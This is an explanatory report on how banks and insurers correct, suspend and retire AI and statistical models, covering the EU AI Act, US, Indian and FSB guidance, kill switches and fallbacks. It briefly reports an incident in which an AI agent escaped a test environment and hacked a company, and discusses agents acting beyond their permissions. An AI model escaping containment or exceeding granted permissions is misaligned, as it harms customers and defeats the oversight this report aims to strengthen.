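# Correcting, revising and shutting down AI systems in regulated firms

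## What correction, revision and shutdown mean, and why firms need them

Banks, insurers and brokers use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide on loan applications, set insurance prices, identify suspicious payments and handle claims. The AI either makes the decision or prepares it for staff. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, reports in *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023) that more and more banks use machine learning in lending without their customers knowing. A public supervisor oversees all these firms and can examine their systems and object to them. When a system goes wrong, the firm has to correct the decisions already made, repair the system, and sometimes take it out of use.

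Most of these practices are older than AI. *Humans keeping AI in check* (Prenio and Yong, 2021) compared guidance from financial authorities in nine jurisdictions and found that most of the issues AI raises in finance had already come up with traditional statistical models. Banks already had internal rules for approving, checking, changing and retiring models, known as model risk management. Supervisors now extend these rules to AI.

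### Models, thresholds, training and validation

A model is a calculation that turns data about a case into an estimate that the firm acts on. In lending, the data might be an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and the estimate might be the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. To turn the estimate into a decision, the lender sets a decision threshold, the value at which the answer changes from yes to no. If the threshold is 8 percent, an applicant with an estimated risk of 7 percent gets the loan and one with 9 percent does not. Moving the threshold changes many decisions without changing the model.

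In older systems, a programmer writes the rules. In machine learning, developers train a model by giving an algorithm many past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that customers did or did not repay. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's estimates fit those outcomes. Nobody writes the resulting rule down, so bad data can produce a bad model even when every line of code is correct.

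Supervisors usually use "validation" to mean a check, independent of the developers, that a model is fit for its intended use. Data scientists also use the word for a step within training, when they compare candidate models on data they have held back. BaFin's *Big data and artificial intelligence*, a set of principles from 2021, calls for validation before a model goes into use, at fixed intervals afterwards, and when circumstances change, for instance after an economic shock or a systematic shift in the incoming data.

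Regulators differ on what separates a model from ordinary software, and the definition decides which tools fall under model risk management. The June draft of the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) used a broad definition, under which even a spreadsheet for pricing loans becomes a model once a bank uses it to set lending rates. US regulators had chosen a narrower one in April. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the supervisor of US national banks, excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The US guidance also does not cover generative AI and AI agents (systems that plan and carry out actions in other systems with limited human involvement), because regulators consider them new and fast-changing. India's final text of December 2026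 is closer to the US definition. According to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*, it excludes purely rule-based tools, but the RBI still expects firms to manage the risk of those that matter to their business.

When correcting or stopping a system, it is useful to treat the whole chain as one unit: the data feeds, the model, the threshold, any fixed rules and the software that sends out the answer. A customer who wrongly loses a loan has no reason to care which part was at fault. BaFin also supervises the whole chain, from the source of the data to the business process that uses the result.

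A hypothetical lender uses a model to decide 2,000 loan applications a day, approving 1,200 and declining 800. Then a fault enters the system, and 60 of the 800 daily declines are now wrong, meaning that the system would have approved those applicants if it were working as intended. Even a sound model declines some people who would have repaid, because it can only estimate probabilities, but those declines do not count as errors here.

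### Four interventions

The lender can intervene in four ways, which differ in what they change and for how long.

| Intervention | What changes | Decisions affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual correction (override) | A single output or decision | That one | Lasting, for that case |
| Revision | The system itself: its data, parameters, rules, prompts or permissions | All later ones | Until the next revision |
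| Suspension | Whether the firm uses the system | Those that fall within the pause | Temporary, with the intention of returning it to service |
| Decommissioning | Whether the firm uses the system | All later ones | Permanent |

Suppose a member of staff reviews a complaint and reverses one of the 60 wrong declines. That applicant gets the loan, but the other 59 do not, and the system wrongly declines 60 more the next day. A revision that removes the fault prevents new errors but does not help the people the lender has already refused. Suspending the system stops the errors sooner, because nobody has to understand the fault first. But it also leaves 2,000 applications a day undecided unless the lender has staff, simple rules or an older model to fall back on. Decommissioning creates the same problem permanently, so firms normally plan it around a successor.

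Only manual correction fixes past errors. When there are many, the firm has to correct them in bulk by finding the people it harmed and putting the harm right, including through compensation. This work is called remediation, and a firm may still have all of it to do after repairing its model.

BaFin describes a procedure that links these interventions through a series of rising thresholds. When a result crosses the lowest threshold, a person must approve it. At the next threshold, someone must also check the input data for oddities. At the highest, a "stopping rule" applies. Nobody approves the result for the time being, the process halts, and the model goes back to validation, which may lead to recalibration or a different model.

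A kill switch is a prepared mechanism that immediately stops a system, or its power to act, without new code. It is a means of suspension more than a separate intervention, because the firm must still decide whether to repair or retire the system. Writers use the term loosely. Mint, for example, writes of a kill switch to "override or shut down" a model, although overriding a decision is very different from shutting down the system that produced it. If a firm's procedures blur the two, an employee with authority over single cases may wrongly believe that it extends to the system.

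### Erroneous and discontinued systems

Firms take systems out of service for two kinds of reason, and the work that follows depends on which applies.

An erroneous system does something it should not. Its outputs may be wrong because of bad data, a coding mistake or a false assumption. Staff may misread its outputs or use it for a purpose it wasn't built for. It may also act outside its limits, as when an agent with permission to prepare payments starts sending them. The Reserve Bank of India counts errors and misapplication among the sources of model risk, along with models becoming unsuitable over time, which can cause a once-good model to fail without anyone making a new mistake.

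A firm may discontinue a system that still works perfectly because the firm has a better one, a change in the law forbids the old one, the system costs more than it earns, or the supplier has withdrawn it. The firm usually has no victims to find and often has time to plan. The Indian draft allowed for retired models to stay in use as a backup or benchmark, which is sensible for a sound model but not for one with a known fault.

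The two conditions can coincide. A firm may discover a fault, decide that a repair is not worth the money, and retire the system. It then risks treating the retirement as an ordinary replacement and closing the case while applicants the system wrongly refused still don't have their loans.

### How harm grows with time

If a fault causes a steady number of wrong decisions a day, the total is that number multiplied by the days until the firm finds the fault and stops it:

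total wrong decisions = wrong decisions per day × (days until someone notices + days from noticing to stopping)

At 60 wrong declines a day, the lender would make 1,800 in 30 days and 21,900 in a year. If staff notice the problem on day 20 and debate it for ten days, 600 of the 1,800 happen during the debate.

The daily figure is high because every application passes through the same calculation, whereas a loan officer's mistaken idea affects only the applications that officer handles. BaFin names this scaling of errors as a typical risk of algorithmic decisions. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, warn that a model may repeat one fault across thousands of decisions before anyone notices the pattern.

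Wells Fargo, a large US bank, is a real example of this multiplication. From 2011 to 2018, it failed to offer mortgage modifications (easier terms for borrowers in difficulty) to people who qualified, because the formulas it used to assess them contained errors. The bank identified the calculation error in 2013, according to a summary by NAFCU, a trade association of US credit unions, but concluded that it did not harm borrowers, and reversed that view only in March 2018, about five years later. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that the bank had wrongly denied thousands of modifications and that some customers lost their homes to wrongful foreclosure. Remediation for mortgage borrowers, covering miscalculated fees as well as denials, came to at least $195 million, according to the bureau's order as quoted in GlobeSt's *Wells Fargo Hit With $3.7B Fine From CFPB* (2022).

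As far as the published findings show, the case involved faulty formulas and weak internal controls, not machine learning. It is still good evidence for the second term in the sum, the days between noticing and stopping, because the delay came from a human judgement that the error was harmless. A more complex model is unlikely to make that judgement easier.

The formula is a simplification. A fault that develops gradually does not produce the same number of errors each day, and some errors do more harm than others. An applicant who borrows elsewhere the next morning is harmed less than one who loses a house purchase. A day can also be too long a unit. In automated trading, a fault can do its damage within an hour, as one did at the US broker Knight Capital in 2012.

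### Bought models, customers' rights and services that must go on

Many firms buy their models, or buy scores produced by other firms' models. The Reserve Bank of India holds a firm accountable for the outcomes of every model it uses, whoever built it. Its final guidance keeps this rule but eases the validation requirements for third-party models. Kumari (2026) reports in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* that if a supplier will not reveal a model's design or training data, a bank may instead test the outputs against benchmarks and past results.

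An error at Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, showed this dependence in practice. In March 2022 a coding error led Equifax to supply lenders with inaccurate credit scores, for hundreds of thousands of consumers according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* records that the bureau had put "test code" into a live server that ran a scoring model. Equifax received a $15 million penalty, which also covered its handling of consumers' disputes. But a lender that had relied on the scores still had to find its own wrong decisions, and it could not fix the error at the source. Duffus and May observe that the vendor often also holds the power to take a system offline, unless the contract gives it to the bank. The buyer can still correct single decisions, change its own threshold, or stop using the output.

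Firms need to be able to correct individual results manually, even when a system performs well on average, because customers have rights over decisions and data that affect them. These rights differ by country, and Prenio and Yong cite two examples. Under Singapore's principles, firms should let customers appeal against AI-driven decisions and should take verified new information into account. In the US, consumers have the right to have mistakes in their credit reports fixed. If an applicant's file contains somebody else's debt, the firm needs a person who can change that applicant's result, because retraining the model would not fix it.

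Some services also have to continue when the model stops. BaFin gives the example of a motor insurer that sets its prices from live driving data. If the data feed fails, the policies stay in force and still have to be priced, so the insurer should be able to record the data some other way or give customers a general discount in the meantime.

### The cost of stopping and of not stopping

A firm that cannot work without a system will hesitate to stop it. Duffus and May write that if management will not disable a failing system because critical processes have no fallback and would stop with it, the kill switch "exists only on paper". They also cite a survey of 230 US banking professionals, though their argument does not depend on it. About 72 percent named either kill switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared, but the combined figure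 does not show how many chose kill switches. Duffus and May both work for Wolters Kluwer, which ran the survey and sells compliance products.

Stopping a system too readily also harms people. On the day the invented lender suspends its model, it prevents 60 wrong declines but interrupts 2,000 applications, of which the model would have decided 1,940 correctly. With no fallback, stopping is better only if one wrong decline does more harm than about 33 delayed answers (2,000 divided by 60). If a fallback can promptly handle half the applications, the figure drops to about 17, assuming the fallback makes no more mistakes than a sound model would. For a consumer loan delayed by a day or two, most people would probably accept either ratio as a reason to stop. For a system that releases wages or blocks stolen cards, stopping for a few hours could do more harm than the fault.

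There is often a middle option. The Reserve Bank of India includes restrictions on use, along with decommissioning, among the responses to a model that has become too risky. If the lender has good reason to believe that the fault affects only declines, it could let the approvals go out and send just the 800 declines to staff, which would cut the manual work by more than half.

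## What laws and supervisors require

Regulators limit how a firm can weigh 60 wrong declines against 2,000 interrupted applications, and how much they limit it depends on the kind of text. A binding law creates duties that an authority can enforce, usually with fines. Supervisory guidance describes how a supervisor expects a well-run firm to behave, and a firm that departs from it may have to explain why. Supervisors also write material on what their examiners, the staff who inspect firms, should look at.

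Among the main texts, only the EU's AI Act creates a binding duty, specific to AI, to be able to stop a system, and it covers few financial uses. Trading algorithms are subject to older, separate rules on kill functions. The texts that cover AI agents in the most detail have the least legal force.

### Which financial uses the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Two are specific to finance: judging individuals' creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The Act expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Motor insurance, loans to companies and securities trading are not on the list either. The hypothetical lender is covered if its applicants are private individuals.

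These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). A European bank therefore has no duty under the AI Act to be able to stop its credit model until December 2027.

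Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system already in service when these duties start to apply is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. A major revision can therefore make an old credit model subject to these duties, which gives a firm a reason to put off a revision that the model needs.

In a March 2026 opinion, the European Central Bank asked lawmakers to exclude generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, from the high-risk category because people can read and understand them. GFMA (2026), a trade body for large financial and capital market firms, quotes the opinion. Many traditional credit scorecards are logistic regressions, so the exclusion would take a large share of existing lending models out of the Act. But a bank still needs to be able to stop these models, because a readable model can run for years on a wrong formula,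 as Wells Fargo's mortgage calculations did.

### What the Act requires when a system goes wrong

The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. A bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer, while a bank that builds one for its own use is both provider and deployer.

Article 14 requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act thus treats correction and stopping as separate abilities, and a system that offers only one of them falls short. It does not define a safe state for each industry. For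 a lender, a sensible reading is that unfinished applications wait in a queue for staff, and that the system does not decline them by default or pay out half of them. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

If a provider has reason to think that its system does not comply with the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately bring the system into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching more customers, and recalling it means getting it back from deployers or taking it out of service at their premises. The provider must tell the deployers concerned. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

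Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system, even as instructed, may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. For banks and insurers, the authority is normally their financial supervisor. These firms meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law, but the duty to suspend still applies to them. Breaches of Article 20 or 26 can cost a firm up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

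It is unclear how these articles apply to the lender's 60 wrong declines a day. If a fault in the income field causes them and affects applicants at random, a lender that bought the model may have no duty under Article 26(5) to suspend it, because a random refusal of a consumer loan may not count as a risk to fundamental rights. If the same fault mostly affects women, it may be discriminatory, and the lender must suspend the model. A lender that built the model would have to act under Article 20 in both cases, because high-risk systems must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and a model that misreads incomes arguably does not.

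Under both articles, "reason to consider" is enough, and the firm does not need proof. A bank that finds an error and concludes that nobody was harmed, as Wells Fargo did in 2013, would have to be able to defend that conclusion to the authority.

These articles do not cover who handles the 2,000 applications in the meantime. Another EU law does: the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Under DORA, firms must have continuity plans for their information technology, test them at least yearly for the systems that support their work, and report major incidents. DORA covers AI like any other software. But staff may not think to report a model that runs smoothly and gives wrong answers, because it does not look like a technology incident.

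### The United States: guidance for models, examiner material for agents

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2 and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. It covers model development, validation, monitoring and governance, as well as models bought from vendors. It creates no enforceable standards, and the regulators say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but a smaller bank may still need it if it uses many complex models or does more than ordinary community banking. The regulators also withdrew older papers, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

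None of this frees a bank from liability for what its models do. The CFPB's case against Wells Fargo rested on consumer protection law, which applies whether or not a bank follows model guidance. Since 2022, US banks have also had to notify their regulator within 36 hours of a computer incident serious enough to disrupt their operations. A credit model that wrongly declines applicants but otherwise runs normally would probably not trigger this rule or DORA's.

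The April guidance leaves out generative AI and agents, and the regulators planned a request for information about them. On 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54) introduced a framework that examiners can use to assess these systems. Following an executive order of October 2026, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence, together with their expected capabilities, so the term is not limited to machines that surpass humans.

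The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars:

- **Purpose:** the actions the bank permits the system or agent to take.
- **Risk:** the consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose.
- **Control:** the measures that may prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions.
- **Oversight:** who monitors the system and who is accountable for its use.
- **Resilience:** the bank's ability to detect, contain, recover from and remediate failures while critical work continues.
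- **Assurance:** the evidence that the controls still work.

For stopping a system, resilience is the most important pillar, because it joins containing a failure to continuing the work.

The framework also gives an example of how to sort systems into risk tiers. A system's tier may depend on the possible consequences of its use, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. This corrects a weakness in the April guidance, which excludes purely rule-based software no matter how much it can do.

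The OCC's framework has little force, and its wording is permissive throughout. For example, control intensity "could" rise with the consequences of failure, and riskier uses "may" warrant tighter limits. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite for it. An examiner who finds that a bank cannot stop its AI agent would therefore probably have to base any criticism on existing standards for operational risk. The framework is also for the OCC's own examiners, so it does not cover insurers, brokers or banks that other agencies supervise. The OCC plans to update it regularly.

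### India: kill switches by name

Unlike the US regulators, the Reserve Bank of India covered AI in the same guidance as other models. Its June 2026 draft applies to banks, non-bank lenders and credit bureaus, among others. Each firm would need a board-approved framework, an inventory of all models and a risk tier for each model. A board committee would have to approve the riskiest models before they are used.

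Paragraph 60 has the clearest wording on stopping AI models among the supervisory texts. Firms should have "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements" for their AI models, put people in command of them, and periodically review outputs for anomalies. Under the next paragraphs, the people involved need enough expertise to challenge an output, and the firm should allow for fatigue and excessive trust in the machine. It should also periodically review past overrides, incidents and near misses, and strengthen its arrangements accordingly.

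The draft covers fallbacks separately, under business continuity. Under paragraph 43, firms should plan for a model becoming unavailable, deteriorating or failing. Possible fallbacks are manual work, substitution and back-up arrangements. Under paragraph 44, firms should tell everyone affected about a decommissioning in good time. Contracts for bought models should include terms on continuity and exit. Firms should also be able to recover from failed changes, and paragraph 56 adds tighter controls for models that update automatically.

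The Reserve Bank of India's draft does not require a rehearsal, so a firm could install a kill switch and name a fallback in its continuity plan without ever testing the two together. Breaches and other serious concerns go to the board's risk committee, but the draft does not require firms to report a model failure to the central bank.

The final text of December 2026 still includes a kill switch provision, according to Mint. Like the draft, the final text is guidance and carries less force than the Reserve Bank's binding Directions, which prevail over the draft if they conflict.

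### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The Financial Stability Board brings together national financial authorities and international standard-setters. It cannot bind firms, but its members supervise most of the world's large banks, and its wording often appears in national guidance. It published a draft of twelve practices on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October.

The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists a kill switch as one of six common forms of human oversight. The others range from human approval of every decision to a customer's right to appeal. The term "kill switch" covers both a complete shutdown and a handover in which staff gradually take back the work. A gradual handover disrupts customers less, but a firm with no other kind of kill switch cannot stop an agent that is sending money to the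 wrong accounts. The draft suggests other protections for that case, such as dual authorisation for payments above a set value and no direct access for agents to payment systems.

The FSB draft describes exit strategies for bought AI in important and risky uses, which may involve switching to another supplier or carrying on the service by hand. Responding to the consultation, AI Standards Lab questioned whether staff would still have the skills to take over. People get worse at assessing loans when a model does it for them, for example. This is a strong objection, because the fallback weakens as the firm comes to depend on the system. AI Standards Lab also warned that a second supplier may not help much, since models from different suppliers can fail in the same way.

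The final version is stricter on agents than the draft, which listed human approval points as one of several steps firms might take. According to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, the final version describes more intensive human oversight as "critical" in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The board attributed the change to feedback on the draft, growing interest among financial firms and the particular risks of agents. The Reuters report also mentions a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

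The board also dropped the draft's suggestion, opposed by GFMA, to adapt personnel controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it instead warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It adds, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. Removing an agent's access to accounts and other systems is therefore safer than telling it to stop, because a manager cannot count on it to understand what stopping includes, as an employee would.

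### The United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since 17 May 2024 to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The same principles apply to AI models as to any others. When a model performs badly, the firm should consider an overlay, which is a documented adjustment to the model's outputs, or restrict the model's use. The need for a fallback comes from separate, binding rules on operational resilience. Firms must keep disruption to important services within a tolerable level and test whether they can do so.

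Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers models, explicitly including AI and machine learning, from design to decommissioning.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore opened a consultation on guidelines for AI risk management on 13 November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. Its proposal covers generative AI and agents as well as older models, and would give firms twelve months to adapt after the final text appears.

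### What the texts require, compared

| Text | Force | Able to stop? | Fallback? | Test the stop? | Report the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, from December 2027 for credit scoring and for life and health insurance | Yes | No specific duty | No specific duty | Yes, to the provider and the authority |
| EU DORA | Binding since January 2025 | No specific duty for AI | Yes, through continuity plans | Continuity plans, at least yearly | Yes, major technology incidents |
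| US model risk guidance | Not enforceable; excludes generative AI and agents | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | Not under this text; a separate 36-hour rule covers serious computer incidents |
| OCC framework | For examiners | Examiners may consider whether the bank can contain a failure | Examiners may consider whether critical work continues | Testing is one of the sixteen components | Reporting is one of the sixteen components |
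| Reserve Bank of India, June draft | Guidance | Yes, including kill-switch arrangements | Yes | No, only periodic review of oversight | To the board's risk committee |
| FSB, June draft | Not binding | One option among several | Yes, for bought AI in important, risky uses | Scenario tests, not specific to the stop | Voluntary sharing of information |
| UK SS1/23 | Guidance | Restrict a model that performs badly | Under separate resilience rules | Under separate resilience rules, for important services | Under a general duty to keep the regulator informed |

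The requirements in the testing column are the weakest. Where tests are compulsory, they check whether the service survives a disruption. A bank can pass by simulating a power failure, without learning whether it can switch off the loan model separately or what would happen to applications the model is already processing.

Reporting has a different gap. The duties outside the AI Act mostly concern disruption, so quiet errors may never reach the regulator.

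### The industry's objections and the answer of proportionality

GFMA broadly supported the draft practices but did not want supervisors to turn them into detailed requirements. It argued that rigid rules for particular technologies would soon be out of date, and that firms operating in many countries already face conflicting definitions and duplicate obligations. It was also concerned that supervisors might come to treat the draft's case studies as expected practice.

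GFMA objected in particular to requiring human oversight in every case. For low-risk and internal uses, it prefers automated controls and alerts to manual checks that add nothing, and it wants supervisors to judge oversight by whether it works in practice. The objection is persuasive for routine review, because a person who clicks "approve" 2,000 times a day is unlikely to catch 60 errors. But it doesn't justify doing without a way to stop the system, which takes no staff time on an ordinary day.

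The industry's case on exit strategies is harder to answer. GFMA wrote that firms may have no adequate replacement for an AI system and may lack the bargaining power to get better terms from the few companies that supply the large models. It wants authorities to treat this concentration as a problem of the whole financial system. If there is no other supplier and, as AI Standards Lab fears, staff can no longer do the work, a firm can only use the system less. The Reserve Bank of India draft would confine AI to work in which the firm can manage the risk effectively, and the FSB draft accepts that a firm may have to turn down a supplier's system altogether.

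The industry also fears having to report the same failure several times. GFMA suggested the board's existing common format for incident reports as a model. It also asked for clearer categories of AI failure, such as drift or a malicious prompt, and for an explanation of how these fit into the reports firms already file on cyber and technology incidents. Clearer categories would also help staff see that a quiet failure, such as a drifting credit model, belongs in a report.

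GFMA, an industry body, asked for two additions. It wanted the final text to cover monitoring agents while they run, because approval before launch is not enough for systems whose capabilities may change afterwards. It also suggested a case study on retiring an AI system, an area where it considers industry practice immature.

Supervisors generally expect stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, a principle called proportionality. The FSB expects more of large, complex and closely connected firms and of AI in critical functions, and allows smaller firms to apply only the practices relevant to them. The OCC also ties controls to the consequences of failure. Article 14 of the AI Act likewise requires oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and context.

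Proportionality makes the rules workable, but it leaves room for dispute over who decides how much a system matters. GFMA believes firms are best placed to judge this. Firms do know their own systems best, but they also save money with every system they place in a low tier, and an outsider will find a wrong rating hard to spot before something fails. The AI Act limits this discretion by listing the high-risk uses in advance. The Reserve Bank of India draft leaves the rating to the firm but does not let a low score on one factor dilute a high score on another. The hypothetical lender's model might be a simple formula that scores low for complexity, but it would still belong in a high tier because it decides 2,000 applications a day.

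## Preparing and rehearsing a stop before the system goes live

Most supervisory texts do not require a test of the stop itself, so the hypothetical lender has to set its own. This is easiest before launch, while no customer depends on the system. The natural order is to list the system's connections, name the people who may stop it, write down when they should, build the fallback, save a working version, agree on the supplier's duties, and rehearse the whole sequence.

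### How ready US banks are

The survey of 230 US banking professionals that Duffus and May cite comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), which covers the first half of the year. Each person chose one of four answers to the question "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Eighty-seven people (38 percent) chose regulatory reporting of AI failures, 79 (34 percent) chose kill-switch protocols, and the rest chose customer remediation or preparedness for attacks.

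Only 34 percent of the survey's 230 respondents named kill switches when asked which of four areas was weakest. American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, adds together the two leading answers, and the survey does not support it. Respondents had to name an area even if their bank was well prepared. A banker whose firm tests its kill switch every month may still rank it last, while one whose firm has no switch may think reporting is even worse. The true share of banks without a kill switch could therefore be lower than 34 percent or higher than 72. The respondents are also individuals, some of whom may work for the same bank.

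Some banks may have few or no AI systems to shut down. Wolters Kluwer (2026) reported in February that 31.8 percent of 148 financial institutions had AI or machine learning in production.

The surveyor also misread its own figures. In a press release of 28 May, Wolters Kluwer (2026) wrote that 34.35 percent of respondents said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". On a web page promoting the survey, Wolters Kluwer (2026) presented a share of respondents as "over 70 percent of institutions". The company sells compliance products, so it gains if banks feel unprepared. Its data support the narrower claim that these bankers named reporting and stopping as their weakest area more often than remediation or defence against attacks.

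### Listing what feeds the system and what depends on it

A stop affects more than the model, so the lender first needs a list of the connected parts that feed the model and those that depend on its answers. People forget the dependent parts more easily because these cause no trouble until the answers stop.

| Connected part | Relation to the model | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income data feed | Feeds it | A change of format makes the model misread incomes |
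| Credit bureau score | Feeds it | An error at the bureau also reaches any rule or reserve model that uses the score |
| Payout system | Depends on it | Approved loans get stuck, or go out twice when the model returns |
| Letters to applicants | Depend on it | Software treats a missing answer as a refusal and sends the letter |
| Forecasts of loan losses | Depend on it | The forecast goes on using old estimates and nobody notices |

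The list should also record who is responsible for each system. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that the OCC envisages an inventory linking each use of AI to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fail-over arrangements. Duffus and May write that many banks cannot produce a current inventory sorted by risk, but they give no figure.

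AI in bought software is the hardest to list. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that many vendors build their products on another company's AI engine. A bank may therefore rely on a firm with which it has no contract. A vendor can also add AI to a product the bank already uses. According to the FSB draft, some large international banks read vendors' release notes to catch new AI features that nobody at the bank has approved.

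A list of a system's connections compiled from questionnaires contains only what people remember. Comparing it with network traffic, access accounts and supplier invoices will usually reveal connections that nobody mentioned.

### Who may stop the system

At the lender, the power to stop the model could go to the business owner (the head of consumer lending), the risk function or the operator on duty. The business owner knows best how a stop would affect customers and the firm, but is also responsible for lending volumes and so has a reason to delay. The risk function has no sales target, but its staff mostly work office hours and know the system through reports, so they may not realise that stopping the model also stops the payouts. The operator sees the alarms and can act within minutes. However, operators are often junior, and one who fears blame for 2,000 interrupted applications will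 phone others for permission first.

The FSB draft describes meaningful oversight as people having enough "ability, authority, and incentive" to intervene. The business owner tends to lack the incentive, the risk function tends to lack the ability to act at short notice, and the operator tends to lack the authority. Authority is the easiest of the three to supply because the firm can grant it in writing.

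A sensible arrangement lets the operator stop the model immediately, without asking permission, whenever one of the written conditions applies. The business owner and the risk function then have two hours to decide whether it stays off. If they disagree, it stays off, and restarting it requires the risk function's consent. The lender receives its 2,000 applications over a ten-hour day, or 200 an hour, so a mistaken stop delays about 400 answers before someone senior reviews it. A consumer lender can tolerate that delay. A firm that processes urgent payments might instead let the operator restrict the system and keep a senior manager on call to order a full stop.

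Duffus and May argue that a named person should decide whether to stop a system, because committees that share accountability tend to stall when speed matters. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor that responded to the FSB's consultation, adds that when risk, cyber, data and supplier teams each own part of a system, nobody is accountable for the whole. Both have products to sell, but a firm can check the argument by asking its staff who would decide whether to stop the system tonight.

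A firm needs more than one person who can stop the system, because people sleep and take holidays. A 40-hour office week leaves 128 of 168 hours uncovered. If the lender's website is as busy at weekends as on weekdays, a fault that starts on Friday evening will produce 120 wrong declines before anyone arrives on Monday. Each authorised person therefore needs deputies in a fixed order, a time limit for answering the phone, and access to the controls that has been shown to work, since deputies often have the authority on paper but no password. In faster businesses, even a good rota is too slow. Knight Capital lost $440 million within 45 minutes, according to American Banker, so a trading firm needs automatic limits as well as a person.

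The operator also needs time to monitor each system. Greenberg Traurig notes that, under the OCC's framework, monitoring that leaves too little time to intervene may undermine oversight. Someone with the authority to stop thirty systems probably can't pay enough attention to each while watching them all at once.

### Writing down the conditions for a stop

Sultan Meghji, a technology consultant and former chief innovation officer of the US deposit insurer, told American Banker that most institutions using AI have not defined abnormal behaviour, so nobody would use the off switch until the damage was done. He offers no data for "most", but the problem is real, because an operator who has the authority to stop a system but no criteria for doing so has to improvise.

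A usable condition names an event, the response and the time allowed. The lender might write:

- **A data feed changes its format without notice:** stop the model at once.
- **The system does something outside its permissions:** stop it at once.
- **The supplier reports an error in the model:** decide within one hour.
- **Several complaints point to the same wrong reason for refusal:** decide within one working day.

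Other conditions will be numerical, such as a sudden rise in the share of declines, and the monitoring has to supply those figures.

Stop conditions about permissions work best when they are specific enough to test. Mayer Brown gives the example of a customer service agent that may answer questions about accounts and book appointments but may not waive fees or issue refunds. A single waived fee then meets the condition for a stop. According to Mayer Brown's summary, the OCC's framework allows treating activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. This lets the operator stop the agent without first proving that it harmed anyone.

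The conditions should also specify how much to stop. Meghji recommends first slowing the system down, then narrowing what it may do, then having a person review each decision, and only then stopping it completely. For a credit model, this avoids needless disruption. But operators must be free to skip to a complete stop, because an agent that is paying the wrong people will keep paying them while staff try the milder steps.

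### Building the fallback and calculating its capacity

Suppose that with the model off, simple rules can settle 1,200 of the lender's 2,000 daily applications. They might approve small loans to existing customers who have never missed a payment, and decline applicants below the legal age. The other 800 need a person, and staff can decide 500 a day. The remaining 300 join a queue:

backlog = days × (applications − cases settled by rules − cases decided by staff)

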